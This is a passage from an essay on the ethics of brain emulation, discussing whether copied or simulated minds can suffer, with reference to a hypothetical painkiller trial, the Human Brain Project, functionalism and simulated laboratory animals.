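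Unification is also hard to believe about oneself. If it is true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state some distant brain has already been in.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical signals. Surgeons swap small matching pieces of the brains until all the matter from each is at the other end. Zuboff argued that if you were one of these brains, you would finish at the other end without having moved at any moment, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience at every stage, whichever brain one says is at which end.

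*Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) gives a better reason to take Unification seriously. If consciousness depends only on how information is processed, the number of machines doing the processing arguably shouldn't matter. It also isn't clear how to count the machines, since one could regard every wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side and count the computer as two.

Bostrom had already considered that case. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire does not create a second computer, because a signal that met an obstacle on one side could still cross to the other. If engineers put insulation along the line, each half would respond to its own inputs regardless of the other, and there would then be two computers and two experiences.

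In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a computer that guards against errors by simulating a brain three times and taking a majority vote. He asks whether this creates three consciousnesses. If Bostrom is right, it depends on when the computer takes the vote. If it compares the three simulations after every elementary operation, they never become independent and there is one experience. If it votes only at the end, there are three, and the untreated runs contain 750 hours of pain instead of 250. An engineer who wanted to reduce the pain would therefore have the computer vote after every operation.

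Bostrom also argues that the quantity of experience need not be a whole number. Suppose a computer's logic gates each work only 99% of the time, but a run happens to finish without an error. Any exact level of reliability at which experience vanishes would be arbitrary, so he suggests that such a run might contain, say, 0.85 of a mind. The emulation would notice no difference. There would be less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people do. This is no reason to run the trial on unreliable chips, because even a thousand such gates would all work only about four times in 100,000.

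Duplication is the more plausible view. Bostrom's cosmology could be wrong, but even if it is, nobody would withhold an aspirin from a friend because a stranger had an identical headache. Bostrom and Shulman later tentatively adopted Duplication, proposing that, other things being equal, two runs of a program involve twice as much experience as one. They add that running a program faster doesn't reduce the experience in it, so a faster computer would give the company its results sooner without shortening what the emulation experiences.

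### Why the runs have to differ

The company couldn't take advantage of Unification even if it were true. On this view, identical runs would add no suffering, but they are statistically worthless, so the company has to make the runs differ by giving each its own random noise.

The noise makes different neurons fire, so the emulation soon thinks and feels different things in each run. Under Unification, experiences count as one only if they are exactly alike. Once the runs differ, they count separately on both views, and the total goes back to 250 hours.

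The company could reduce the total by making the runs diverge later. If it gives the drug 25 minutes into the injury, it could run those 25 minutes once, save the emulation, and start all 1,000 runs of the last five minutes from that saved copy. The emulation would remember the first 25 minutes in every run but would have lived through them only once. The table gives the unrelieved pain for the 500 runs without the drug.

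| How the company makes the 500 runs | Duplication | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly alike throughout | 250 hours | 30 minutes |
| Different from the start | 250 hours | 250 hours |
| Exactly alike for 25 minutes, then different | 250 hours | 42 hours |
| First 25 minutes run once and saved, then 500 different endings | 42 hours | 42 hours |

The last design would also cut the computing cost of the whole trial from at least $10 million to about $1.7 million at the early prices. The company would learn less about how the pain develops before treatment, but that seems a small loss. Forty-two hours of severe pain is still far more than a review board would allow for a child.

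### Do near-copies count for less?

A defender of the trial could accept Duplication and still deny that 500 similar pains are 500 times as bad as one. Kent explores the same kind of view about good lives, using the example of Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill. Scientists can scan her brain and give her a full and happy life in a sealed virtual world. They could run that same life many times, or run the lives of many different patients once each. One intuition Kent describes, "replication futility", is that running Alice's life again adds nothing of value. Another, "replication inferiority", is that it adds something, but less than running someone else's life would. Someone could hold either intuition and still accept that each run is a separate experience.

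Kent then extends these intuitions to runs that differ slightly. Suppose one of Alice's lives contains a brief glitch, such as a spot in her vision turning a slightly different shade. If an identical life adds nothing, this one can hardly add much, since a change of shade isn't worth a whole extra life. The painkiller company might make the same argument about its runs, which begin in the same state and differ only because of noise.

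But the company needs many runs only if they differ a good deal. To estimate the average pain score to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

n = (1.96 × s / m)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Suppose it wants the average to within 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. If the scores typically differ by only 0.1, four runs are enough. If they typically differ by a whole point, it needs about 384. So either the runs are close to being copies, and the company should make four of them, or it needs hundreds because the emulation's pain varies much more than the shade of a spot.

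Kent has no formula for how similar two lives must be, so the company could insist that a six and a seven from the same mind are still near-copies. It would then need to explain why similar pains should count for less, and Kent's reasons for discounting similar lives don't help. One is that a universe with a billion identical Alices seems less interesting than one with a billion different people. But how bad pain is doesn't depend on how interesting it is, and repeating it doesn't make it less bad when nobody remembers the earlier rounds. Another is that giving Alice every life and the other patients none seems unfair. Fairness would, if anything, count against making one mind's copies bear all the pain.

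Kent also says that if someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, a further promise to replicate that year elsewhere would add little to his gratitude. Parfit seems to have felt something similar. He thought that dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, although the two would together have twice as many years to live. These judgments are about what one person has reason to want for himself, so an outsider can't infer from them how much it matters that two people are in pain.

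One could even treat happy and miserable copies differently. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) describes views on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but no comparable reason to create happy ones. Someone with such a view could be indifferent to a second happy Alice and still object to a second burned emulation.

Kent warns against applying any such discount to people alive today, because claims that a group's members are all alike could easily become a coded way to dehumanise them. The same caution is warranted when a company has several million dollars at stake in the claim that its subjects are all alike.

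### Ending a run

In the earlier trial of a mild appetite suppressant, every run is pleasant and each emulation falls asleep before the company deletes it. The trial still raises the question of whether the company has killed 1,000 people or made one person forget an afternoon.

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops someone's experience and identity. But an emulation could have what he calls a partial death, in which it is destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only the memories made after the backup.

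*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) imagines a conscious robot named Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident. Her friends install her last backup, from five months earlier, in a new body. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August, and she has to retake her knitting course. If the last backup dated from when she was five, the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel suggests that death might then come in degrees. By that measure, as on Parfit's view, losing half an hour would hardly matter.

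But forgetting requires someone who continues to exist afterwards, as Shriya does when she comes home and learns what she missed. If the company makes its runs one after another, it can similarly describe a single patient who keeps waking up with no memory of the last half-hour. If it makes them all at once, 1,000 streams of experience stop together and nobody wakes up. Kent can find no reason why it should matter whether copies live at the same time or in sequence. It would be strange if running them in sequence turned 1,000 deaths into 1,000 lapses of memory.

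Ending a run destroys half an hour of memories and any future that run could have had. The starting file gives nobody a future unless someone runs it again.

Shulman and Bostrom take the loss of future life seriously. They expect commercial pressure to produce digital minds that are psychologically mature and could live for a very long time, but die young because someone wants the hardware for a newer model. If dying early greatly deprives such minds, they have a strong claim to resources to extend their lives. And if death is bad in itself, apart from the years it takes away, the trial looks terrible, because it contains 1,000 deaths in 500 hours of life, whereas human beings live for about 700,000 hours per death.

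That count is right only if each run is a new individual. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. If it is another instance, and the original continues in other runs, perhaps nobody has died.

Storing the emulations would remove the need to settle this. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of the most advanced AI systems save a system's full state whenever they end a run, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the budget on storage. For the painkiller trial, that comes to between $10 and $40 a run, too little to store several petabytes. Their cheaper alternative is to keep enough information to reconstruct the end state later. Here that means the starting file, a record of the inputs, and the number that generated each run's noise.

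With this alternative, the only way to recover the end state is to run the half-hour again. If the emulation is conscious, then on Duplication it would hurt again, and rescuing the 500 untreated emulations would cause another 250 hours of pain. Storing each emulation's changes from the starting file would be much better, if engineers could compress them enough.

### Can anything copyable be wronged?

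Some people go further and conclude that if a mind can be copied and reset, it either has fewer moral claims than ours or isn't conscious at all.

Aaronson comes close to the first position. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. Deleting the last copy of an emulated brain would therefore be murder. He writes that if other copies exist, deletion seems "at worst like property damage".

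Aaronson thinks it is an advantage that this rule doesn't refer to anyone's experience, because nobody then has to decide whether emulations are conscious. But this also means the rule can't guide the painkiller trial, since a painful run and a pleasant one may destroy equally replaceable information. He also explains the wrongness of murder by saying that it deprives society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience, but killing a hermit whom nobody would ever have consulted seems just as wrong. And a company that owns its emulations might try to use the rule's exception for owners.

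In his 2014 talk, Aaronson considers whether anything copyable could be conscious. Perhaps a conscious system has to participate fully in the arrow of time, by continually amplifying microscopic fluctuations into records that cannot be undone. Such a system might then be impossible to copy exactly. An ordinary computer wouldn't qualify, because engineers can use a digital description of it to copy it and predict what it will do. Getting the trial's random noise from a quantum device wouldn't help, since the computer could still be described digitally, with the noise as just another input.

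If this is right, the trial causes no pain. But Aaronson says he doesn't know whether it is correct and has no prior argument for it he finds convincing. He thinks it deserves attention because it would dissolve so many puzzles about copied minds. That makes the idea worth exploring, but it is a poor reason to run a trial that might burn someone.

In *AIs are not people* (2026), Belrose, who used to study the inner workings of AI systems, argues much more confidently that no AI can ever be conscious or have moral status. Belrose's reason is that people can copy, reset and repeat an AI endlessly, while an organism keeps learning and forgetting and cannot return to an earlier state.

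In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation 1 with Nora Belrose*, Belrose tells the biologist Michael Levin that causing an animal pain is bad partly because nobody can rewind time and undo it. With a simulated pig, Belrose argues, an experimenter could undo the act perfectly by erasing every record of the pain and restoring the program to its earlier state. Levin objects that if the pig had an experience, a reset doesn't change that fact.

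Levin is right. A reset changes only what happens after the pain, so it can't undo the pain in the sense that matters. It does prevent some further harms, such as bad memories and a lasting fear of the experimenter. Resetting the pig may therefore be kinder than leaving it as it is, but that doesn't excuse hurting it.

Belrose also argues that if a program could be happy, a utilitarian should find the happiest possible one and fill the universe with copies of it. Belrose thinks this is absurd and concludes that programs can't be happy. Levin points out that someone could also breed vast numbers of rats with their pleasure centres permanently switched on. Belrose answers that each rat would be unique, with its own memories. But the same is true of each run in the painkiller trial, because of the noise. Kent worries about a similar future, in which an AI runs the most easily emulated human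 life everywhere, but concludes only that we should work out what copies are worth before telling an AI to maximise the number of lives.

### A human being with a backup

Suppose doctors invent a machine that can record a living person in every relevant detail and rebuild her from the record. A nurse has herself recorded on Monday. On Tuesday someone burns her arm for half an hour and then kills her painlessly. On Wednesday the machine rebuilds her, and she remembers nothing after Monday.

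It still matters that someone burned the nurse, because her backup doesn't make the burn hurt less. The machine's arrival at the hospital changed nothing in her brain, so she was still conscious. The killing is harder to judge, and may be less bad than an ordinary murder because she has lost only a day. Schwitzgebel thinks firefighters should probably rescue an ordinary couple before two robots with recent backups. The nurse's backup is likewise a reason to save someone else first.

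Aaronson could reply that the machine may be impossible, because nobody knows whether a brain has a level at which it can be copied. He accepts that if such machines became routine, educated people might come to agree that brains do have such a level. His conjecture would then imply that the nurse had never been conscious, and it would be more sensible to give up the conjecture than to accept that. A working copy of a particular person would raise this difficulty, but a generic emulation copies nobody and so can't show that anybody is copyable.

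Belrose could say that the nurse remains a living organism with a history, whatever machines exist. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Belrose disagrees, arguing that both origin and material matter. A real banknote differs from a perfect counterfeit only in its history, and a bridge can't be built out of just any material.

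But unlike a banknote's value, which depends on who issued it, the pain of a burn doesn't depend on where the victim came from. Shulman and Bostrom's principles apply only to beings with the same conscious experience, so if silicon can't produce experience, as breadsticks can't hold up a bridge, the principles don't apply to a silicon emulation. Belrose may be right about silicon, but then the emulation would lack moral status because it felt nothing, and how easily it could be copied would be irrelevant.

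People who could be copied would need some new rules. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would stop anyone from winning elections that way, perhaps by making each person share her vote with her copies. They suggest judging rules for digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same rules for humans with the same abilities. Most people could probably accept shared votes, and perhaps a lighter sentence for killing someone who had a recent backup, but it is hard to imagine them accepting a law that let a drug company burn anyone with such a backup.

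## The Human Brain Project: would a brain model be a person?

In 2013, the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, and whether a brain model could feel anything became a question for working scientists. The project's leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer by 2023. A year later, the philosopher Daniel Lim warned that some of the project's models might be persons, in which case it would be wrong to experiment on them or even to switch them off. The project never got close to simulating a whole brain, but Lim's argument would also apply to a later project that did. Unlike the cases so far, this one has to be judged without assuming that the model is conscious.

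### What the project planned and what it delivered

*TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures* quotes the question that introduced the Brain Simulation Platform on the project's website: "Can you imagine a brain and its workings being replicated on a computer?" Researchers were to use the platform to experiment on models of healthy and diseased brains. Markram hoped for better psychiatric medicines. In Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*, he calls today's drugs "largely empirical", meaning that doctors know they help some patients but not really why.

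The simulated brain would not have been a copy of any particular person's, because Markram planned to pool measurements from many laboratories and use general rules to fill in whatever nobody had measured. One person did contribute a great deal. Researchers in Montreal and the German city of Jülich cut the brain of a dead 65-year-old donor into ultra-thin slices and photographed them to make a 3D map called BigBrain. According to The McGill Daily's *Simulating the human brain*, the map is nearly detailed enough to show each cell. That is much too coarse to show the connections that hold memories, so a model based on it would have had the donor's anatomy but not the donor's memories.

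At a conference in Montreal, the neuroscientist Albert Gjedde asked Markram whether he would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that had become conscious. Markram replied that the rights of such a simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the project.

In 2014 hundreds of other neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's management and narrow aims and threatened a boycott. By the following year the organisers had overhauled its governance and were turning it into a supplier of data and computing tools, according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists the aims of the project's final phase, including a shared research infrastructure called EBRAINS, an atlas of the human brain, and models at several scales.

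The project ended in September 2023 without producing a simulated human brain. It had cost €607 million, including partners' contributions, and produced more than 3,000 publications, according to the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. Computing power was one obstacle. The Conversation reported that even the best software on the fastest supercomputers of the time could simulate only 1% of a human brain. Missing data was another obstacle, and Fudan University's later simulation of all 86 billion neurons did not supply that data.

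The project's best-known medical models are of particular people. Viktor Jirsa's team in Marseille uses scans of individual epilepsy patients to build models of their brains, which help surgeons find where the seizures start. Nobody thinks these models are persons. A generic whole brain emulation might have been one, but the project ended without building it.

### Lim's argument

Lim set out his worry in *Brain simulation and personhood* (2014). In steps, it comes to this:

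1. A being with the right mental capacities, such as self-awareness and reason, is a person.
2. A brain has these capacities because of how its parts are organised, so anything organised in the same way has them too.
3. Some of the project's planned models would be organised in the same way as a human brain.
4. So some of the planned models would be persons.
5. It is wrong to experiment on persons without their consent, or to end their existence because an experiment is over.
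6. So some of the planned experiments would be wrong, and so would switching off the models.

This argument does not depend on whose brain the model resembles. If it works, a generic model deserves as much protection as a copy of a particular person would.

The first step is widely accepted. *Animus*, an article on animals with human brain tissue, says it doesn't matter whether a brain is made of carbon or silicon, because "What matters morally is function." But *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* notes that people usually take personhood to require capacities such as autonomy, rationality and sophisticated self-awareness, which even conscious brain tissue would be unlikely to develop without meaningful contact with the outside world. A newly switched-on brain model might be in a similar position.

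Lim's conclusion would then be only slightly too strong. A model that was sentient but not a person could still suffer in a painful experiment. The case against switching it off would be weaker, especially if the engineers saved its final state and could restart it.

None of the models the project built was organised like a human brain, contrary to the claim that they would be. But this was an engineering failure, and the next project might do better. The main philosophical question is whether the right organisation is enough for a mind, as functionalism holds.

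### The case for functionalism

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. The belief that it is raining is a state that the sight of rain normally causes and that makes people who want to stay dry pick up an umbrella. They define pain as the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince, pay attention to the damage and try to stop it. On this view, a silicon system whose states were related to each other in the same ways would have beliefs and pains too.

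In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about a third favoured functionalism about consciousness, more than favoured any rival view but well short of a majority. The McGill Daily therefore overstates the agreement when it reports that most philosophers of mind expect a sufficiently advanced brain simulation to have all the experiences of a real brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a famous argument for functionalism. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) describes a version in which surgeons gradually replace a patient's neurons with electronic parts that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Moravec thought the patient's experience would stay the same.

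The philosopher David Chalmers explained why in 1995. Suppose the patient has a toothache when the operation begins. Because every new part passes on the same signals as the old one, the patient keeps complaining in the same words. If the finished electronic brain feels nothing, the pain must have either vanished when the surgeons replaced a single neuron or faded gradually. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could end the pain. But if the pain faded, then at some stage a clear-headed patient was sincerely reporting a terrible toothache while feeling hardly anything. Chalmers found this implausible too, and concluded that the toothache would remain.

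John Searle, functionalism's best-known critic, accepted that the patient's experience might fade while their behaviour stayed the same. Another reply is that surgeons could never make the replacement parts. Besides passing on electrical signals, real neurons respond to hormones, change shape and release gases that seep into neighbouring cells. The philosopher Rosa Cao has argued that anything able to do all of this would have to be physically very like a neuron. Michele Farisco, Kathinka Evers and Jean-Pierre Changeux, who all worked on the Human Brain Project, cite her argument in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024).

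Cao's argument is a problem for electronic neurons in a living head, which would have to release gas, but a program only has to calculate what the gas would do. It remains an open question whether that calculation is enough to make a brain model a person.

#### A simulated star has no gravity

Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that a simulation of a conscious brain would not be conscious. They defend integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness belongs to physical systems whose parts constrain each other's past and future states in a way that can't be broken down into independent pieces. They compare the simulated brain to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer is a physical system too, but its chips are connected in a completely different way from neurons.

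The comparison with a simulated star is circular, because it works only if pain is like gravity, which a simulated star doesn't have. Functionalists think pain is more like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really does perform, so the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds.

The Human Brain Project ran most of its simulations on ordinary supercomputers, but its researchers in Heidelberg also built BrainScaleS, a machine whose electronic circuits physically behave like neurons. If integrated information theory is right, the same brain model could be unconscious on a supercomputer and conscious on a much larger version of BrainScaleS, even though it would say exactly the same things on both. The painkiller company could then make its trial harmless by running the model on a supercomputer. But it would be relying on a controversial theory, which more than a hundred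 researchers called pseudoscience in an open letter in 2023.

#### How much detail is enough

Someone can accept functionalism and still doubt Lim's conclusion. *Is the mind a program?*, an essay on an online forum, separates two claims that functionalists often treat as one. The theoretical claim is that a simulation that reproduced a brain in arbitrarily fine detail would be conscious. The practical claim is that a simulation would have the same experience as the brain even if it left out the fine detail and ran at normal speed on a computer that could fit on Earth.

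Lim's argument depends on something close to the practical claim, because the project was never going to simulate every molecule. If consciousness depends on details below the level the engineers chose to model, functionalism could be true and every model the project planned could still be unconscious.

### Copying the wiring and copying the biology

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that much probably depends on those lower levels. He challenges the hope that copying a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, would copy a mind. The map omits serotonin, dopamine and hormones, which can change what a neuron does. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, such chemicals affect every neuron and every connection. A sleeping pill changes someone's state of mind within the hour, probably without altering the wiring.

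Mandelbaum thinks this leaves functionalists with an awkward choice. They can say that the organisation that matters lies below the level of whole neurons, perhaps far below it, in which case an emulation needs far more data than its supporters had hoped. Or they can give up functionalism about consciousness and accept that consciousness depends on biology.

The first option is less awkward for drug testing than it sounds. Linssen and Koene, who support brain emulation, include ion concentrations and receptor densities in their description of a brain's state, and a model without chemistry would be useless to the painkiller company anyway. Mandelbaum's point about wiring is therefore a reason to expect delays, but not to think that a model good enough for the trial would feel nothing.

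On the biological theory, which Mandelbaum associates with the philosopher Ned Block, consciousness comes from the particular way living neurons convert information back and forth between electrical and chemical forms. On this theory, a computer that only calculated these conversions would not be conscious, however well it did so.

Block's evidence includes a classic 1960 experiment in which the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They could report only three or four of the twelve letters. But if a signal indicated a row just after the letters had disappeared, they could report nearly all of that row, whichever row it was. Block concludes that they had consciously seen all twelve letters, although most never became available for reporting.

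If Block is right, this counts against global workspace theory, a popular functionalist account on which information is conscious when it is available throughout the mind for speech, reasoning and action. But other researchers explain the result without supposing that people see every letter clearly. Even if Block's reading is correct, the experiment shows at most that one functionalist theory is wrong, not that conscious vision requires living cells.

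The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a broader case in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is, the way a computer's software can be separated from its hardware. He thinks consciousness is probably tied to being alive. A brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body that keeps it alive, and on his view, feelings begin with this regulation. An emulation regulates only a simulated body, and no living thing depends on that regulation to survive.

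The only beings known to feel pain are alive, which fits Seth's view. But every known conscious being also has a brain organised in roughly the same way as other animals' brains, which fits functionalism too. A whole brain emulation would be the first thing to have that organisation without being alive. Seth presents his position as plausible rather than proven, and Mandelbaum likewise says that the biological theory is still a live option but that nobody is in a position to call it true. The company would need much stronger evidence for the theory before it could promise that an untreated run doesn't hurt.

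### The experienced brain

Some of the project's own researchers doubted that a generic brain would be much use. In *To simulate or not to simulate* (2014), the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai and Evers, who led the project's work on ethics and society, examined what a brain simulation could be expected to achieve. Uppsala University, where Evers works, explained in a press release, published by Technology Networks as *Brain simulation raises questions*, that a brain is always the result of what its owner has experienced, so a simulation has to copy an "experienced brain". Evers called this "a daunting task" because so much of that experience consists of the brain's interactions with a body and with other people.

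Farisco (2015) put a related objection more sharply. He wrote that it is impossible to simulate "the brain" because no such thing exists, only billions of different brains. A general simulation would lose what is distinctive about the patient doctors want to treat. Doctors might use the simulation as a template and adapt it to each patient, but Farisco suspected that this would be even harder.

Researchers who want to experiment on a generic emulation face a dilemma. An emulation with a history, including habits, expectations and learned fears, looks very much like a person, but one without a history may not respond to drugs as patients do.

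Pain relief, for example, depends partly on what people have learned about medicine. In 1978 researchers in San Francisco gave dental patients naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, and found that it reduced the relief they got from a placebo. Expecting relief apparently makes the brain release its own opioids. In later experiments, patients got less relief from a painkiller when a machine injected it without their knowledge. An emulation that has never taken a pill, or met anyone who has, presumably expects no relief from one. The company might then underestimate how well its drug would work in a hospital.

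Even so, a brain model without a history could show whether a drug quiets the neurons that carry pain signals, which might be enough for early screening. It would be much less useful for testing treatments for depression or post-traumatic stress, which may depend on the patient's past.

A large study of simpler models gives some idea of how much an average leaves out. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, researchers built personal models for 6,986 people, dividing each brain into 90 regions. For 2,018 of these people, they compared the personal models with ones based on group averages. The personal models matched recorded brain activity 12% better on average, and did better for all but 19 people.

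These figures support Farisco only weakly. A model fitted to one person's scan should match that scan better than an average does. The figures also don't show how much of the difference comes from people's experiences, since genes, age and disease affect brain activity too. Nobody tested whether the personal models were better at predicting responses to a drug.

Giving an emulation an invented past wouldn't do much to help the company escape the dilemma. The emulation might grow up in a simulated town, catch simulated colds and learn that tablets help with headaches. That history would belong to no human being, but if the emulation was conscious, somebody would still have lived through it. Removing the memories from a donor's scan wouldn't help much either, because the emulation might still fear drills after forgetting every visit to the dentist.

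The dilemma is about how useful a model would be, and it doesn't show that it is acceptable to hurt a model without a history. A newborn has hardly any history and can still feel pain. The dilemma does give reason to doubt that engineers can make a model more generic without making it less useful. The more signs of a particular life they remove, the less they can learn from the model about patients, who have all lived particular lives.

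### The project's ethics work

The ethics part that Markram mentioned was substantial. In a catalogue of its publications on ethics and society, the Human Brain Project (2023) states that it devoted about 5% of its budget to the social sciences and humanities. That is roughly €30 million of the final total. The project also published three formal Opinions, none of which is about what scientists might owe to a simulated brain. They cover data protection and privacy, military and other dual uses of brain research, and trust and transparency in AI.

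Independent-minded work on the project's ethics also tended to focus on questions other than whether a brain model would be a person. In *Ethical Challenges of Simulation-Driven Big Neuroscience*, Christen, Biller-Andorno and colleagues (2016) ask whether such a large programme is justified, given that it answers to the taxpayers who fund it and brings together researchers from many fields. They also examine how relying on computers and simulations changes the way scientists work together and produce knowledge. These questions concern researchers and the public, and answering them doesn't require settling whether a model can feel pain.

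This order of priorities made sense at the time, because hospitals were sharing real patients' scans, while the models had no realistic chance of being persons. But some of the project's philosophers did consider machine consciousness. In 2019 Cyriel Pennartz, Farisco and Evers proposed a list of signs that an animal or machine might be conscious, including goal-directed behaviour, memory for particular events and susceptibility to visual illusions.

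The list could be useful for assessing a robot, which may work on quite different principles from a brain. It would be less useful for a whole brain emulation, because an accurate emulation would pass nearly every behavioural test by doing what a brain does, whether or not it feels anything. Functionalists would take its success as strong evidence of consciousness, but someone who held the biological theory would take it only as evidence that the emulation was accurate. Running the tests therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement.

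### Stanford's digital brain

In November 2026 Stanford University launched its Digital Brain Project, with money from private donors. It also aims to model the human brain, but while Markram wanted to build a brain up from its parts, Stanford's researchers will train an AI model to predict what brains do.

The Transmitter reports that their 14,000 hours of recordings will come from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours per person. A powerful MRI scanner tracks blood flow and oxygen to within about a millimetre, so it is good at showing where something happens. A wearable helmet picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons at intervals of thousandths of a second, which makes it good at showing when. Neither can record single neurons across the brain.

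The research will take place in ten campaigns, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention to parts of them, answer questions that test their memory, and describe what they experienced. The researchers will then train a model on the recordings and test its predictions in conditions it wasn't trained on. In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), the psychologist Russell Poldrack calls it "a large artificial neural network model". When Chan's article appeared, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit volunteers.

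Chan reports that the researchers hope to study diagnosis and treatment without using actual people. Daniel Yamins, another of the project's scientists, wants to know where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. With a model that could show this, researchers could try thousands of interventions that no patient could undergo.

Lim's argument, at least in its original form, doesn't apply to a model of this kind. It assumes that the model is organised like a brain, but a network can learn to predict brain activity without being organised that way. Stanford's model might correctly predict the brain activity of someone with a burned hand without containing anything that works like pain, just as a tide table predicts high water at Dover without containing any water. As The Brighter Side of News notes of the 90-region models, a model can reproduce a signal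 without identifying every biological process behind it.

The difference is not absolute. To predict the effect of a new intervention, a model has to capture some of the causes at work. A tide table, for example, could not predict what would happen if engineers built a dam across the harbour. Stanford's researchers also propose a "super-resolution hypothesis". If a model has to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour, they expect it to reveal brain activity in finer detail than either instrument can record, perhaps as fine as electrodes inside the skull would show.

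Even if they are right, a model can represent an organisation without having it. On global workspace theory, for example, a pain is conscious when it is available throughout the mind. Stanford's model might learn that in human brains, the signals of a burn spread from sensory areas to the areas for planning and speech. It would then represent a workspace. But for the model itself to be conscious on this theory, information would have to be available throughout the model to guide its own reasoning and action. Whether any artificial neural network works like that depends on its design, and training it on brain scans doesn't show that it does.

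For the painkiller company, a model like Stanford's would carry much less moral risk than an emulation, but it could not replace one. It might learn how the brain responds to morphine if volunteers took morphine in the scanner. It would have little basis for predicting the effects of a new molecule, because blood flow and magnetic fields don't show which receptors the molecule binds or what then happens inside the cells. To predict those effects, the company would have to add the missing chemistry and the neurons it acts on. The more of these causes the model reproduced, the more Lim's argument would apply to it.

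## Simulated laboratory animals: how to act when suffering is uncertain

Neuroscientists will probably emulate a mouse long before a human, so laboratories will first have to decide how to treat an emulated animal. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg considered someone pinching the tail of an emulated mouse. If the emulation is accurate, it squeals and runs away as a real mouse would, but nobody can prove whether the pinch hurt.

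According to Live Science, Sandberg wrote that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching the simulated one. This concerns the person doing the pinching and would be true even if the mouse felt nothing. Kant objected to cruelty to animals on similar grounds. But the painkiller company's technicians needn't have any cruel impulse, since they only want data. So an objection to their trial has to concern what might happen to the emulation.

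Sandberg proposes what he calls the principle of assuming the most. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as saying that scientists should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it correspondingly. He thinks a laboratory should act as if the emulated mouse might feel the pinch until there is evidence that it doesn't, though he doesn't claim that it does.

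His main reason is that making an emulated animal suffer is a worse mistake than losing some time and data to spare a program that feels nothing. He also said in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that we may have no experience of software suffering simply because we haven't yet had the chance. An emulation copies the inner workings that convince people a mouse can feel pain, so if functionalism is true, the emulation can feel pain too.

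When Ars Technica asked what evidence would let a laboratory stop applying the principle, Sandberg suggested electrical activity unlike the real animal's, or perhaps the equivalent of an epileptic seizure. These signs would also show that a living mouse was unconscious, so an accurate emulation of an awake mouse would never have them, and the principle would always apply to it. An emulation's lack of living cells doesn't exempt it, because it is still uncertain whether feeling requires them, and the principle applies as long as that is uncertain. Anyone who thinks feeling does require living cells will object that Sandberg has ruled out the best evidence.

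### The three Rs in software

The principle has a practical advantage because laboratories can borrow the rules they already follow for live animals. Many of those rules come from the three Rs, which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Replacement means using methods that need no animals, reduction means getting the same information from fewer animals, and refinement means causing less pain and distress to the animals still used. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) suggests that something like the three Rs might also guide research on some digital subjects. He notes that any UK project on living vertebrates or cephalopods, such as octopuses, needs a licence and a cost-benefit assessment.

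Emulation looks like the perfect form of replacement. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, describes an emulated animal as "the ideal lab animal", then asks whether an experiment that is too painful for a real animal is also too painful for the emulation. If it might be, the laboratory has swapped animals that almost certainly feel pain for ones that possibly do. Whether this reduces the expected suffering depends on the numbers. Suppose an experiment needs N real mice or M equally painful runs of an emulated one, and the chance that the emulation is sentient is p. The swap helps only if

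p × M < N.

With 100 mice and 1,000 runs, p must be below 10%. If the laboratory does 100,000 runs because they are cheap, p must be below 0.1%.

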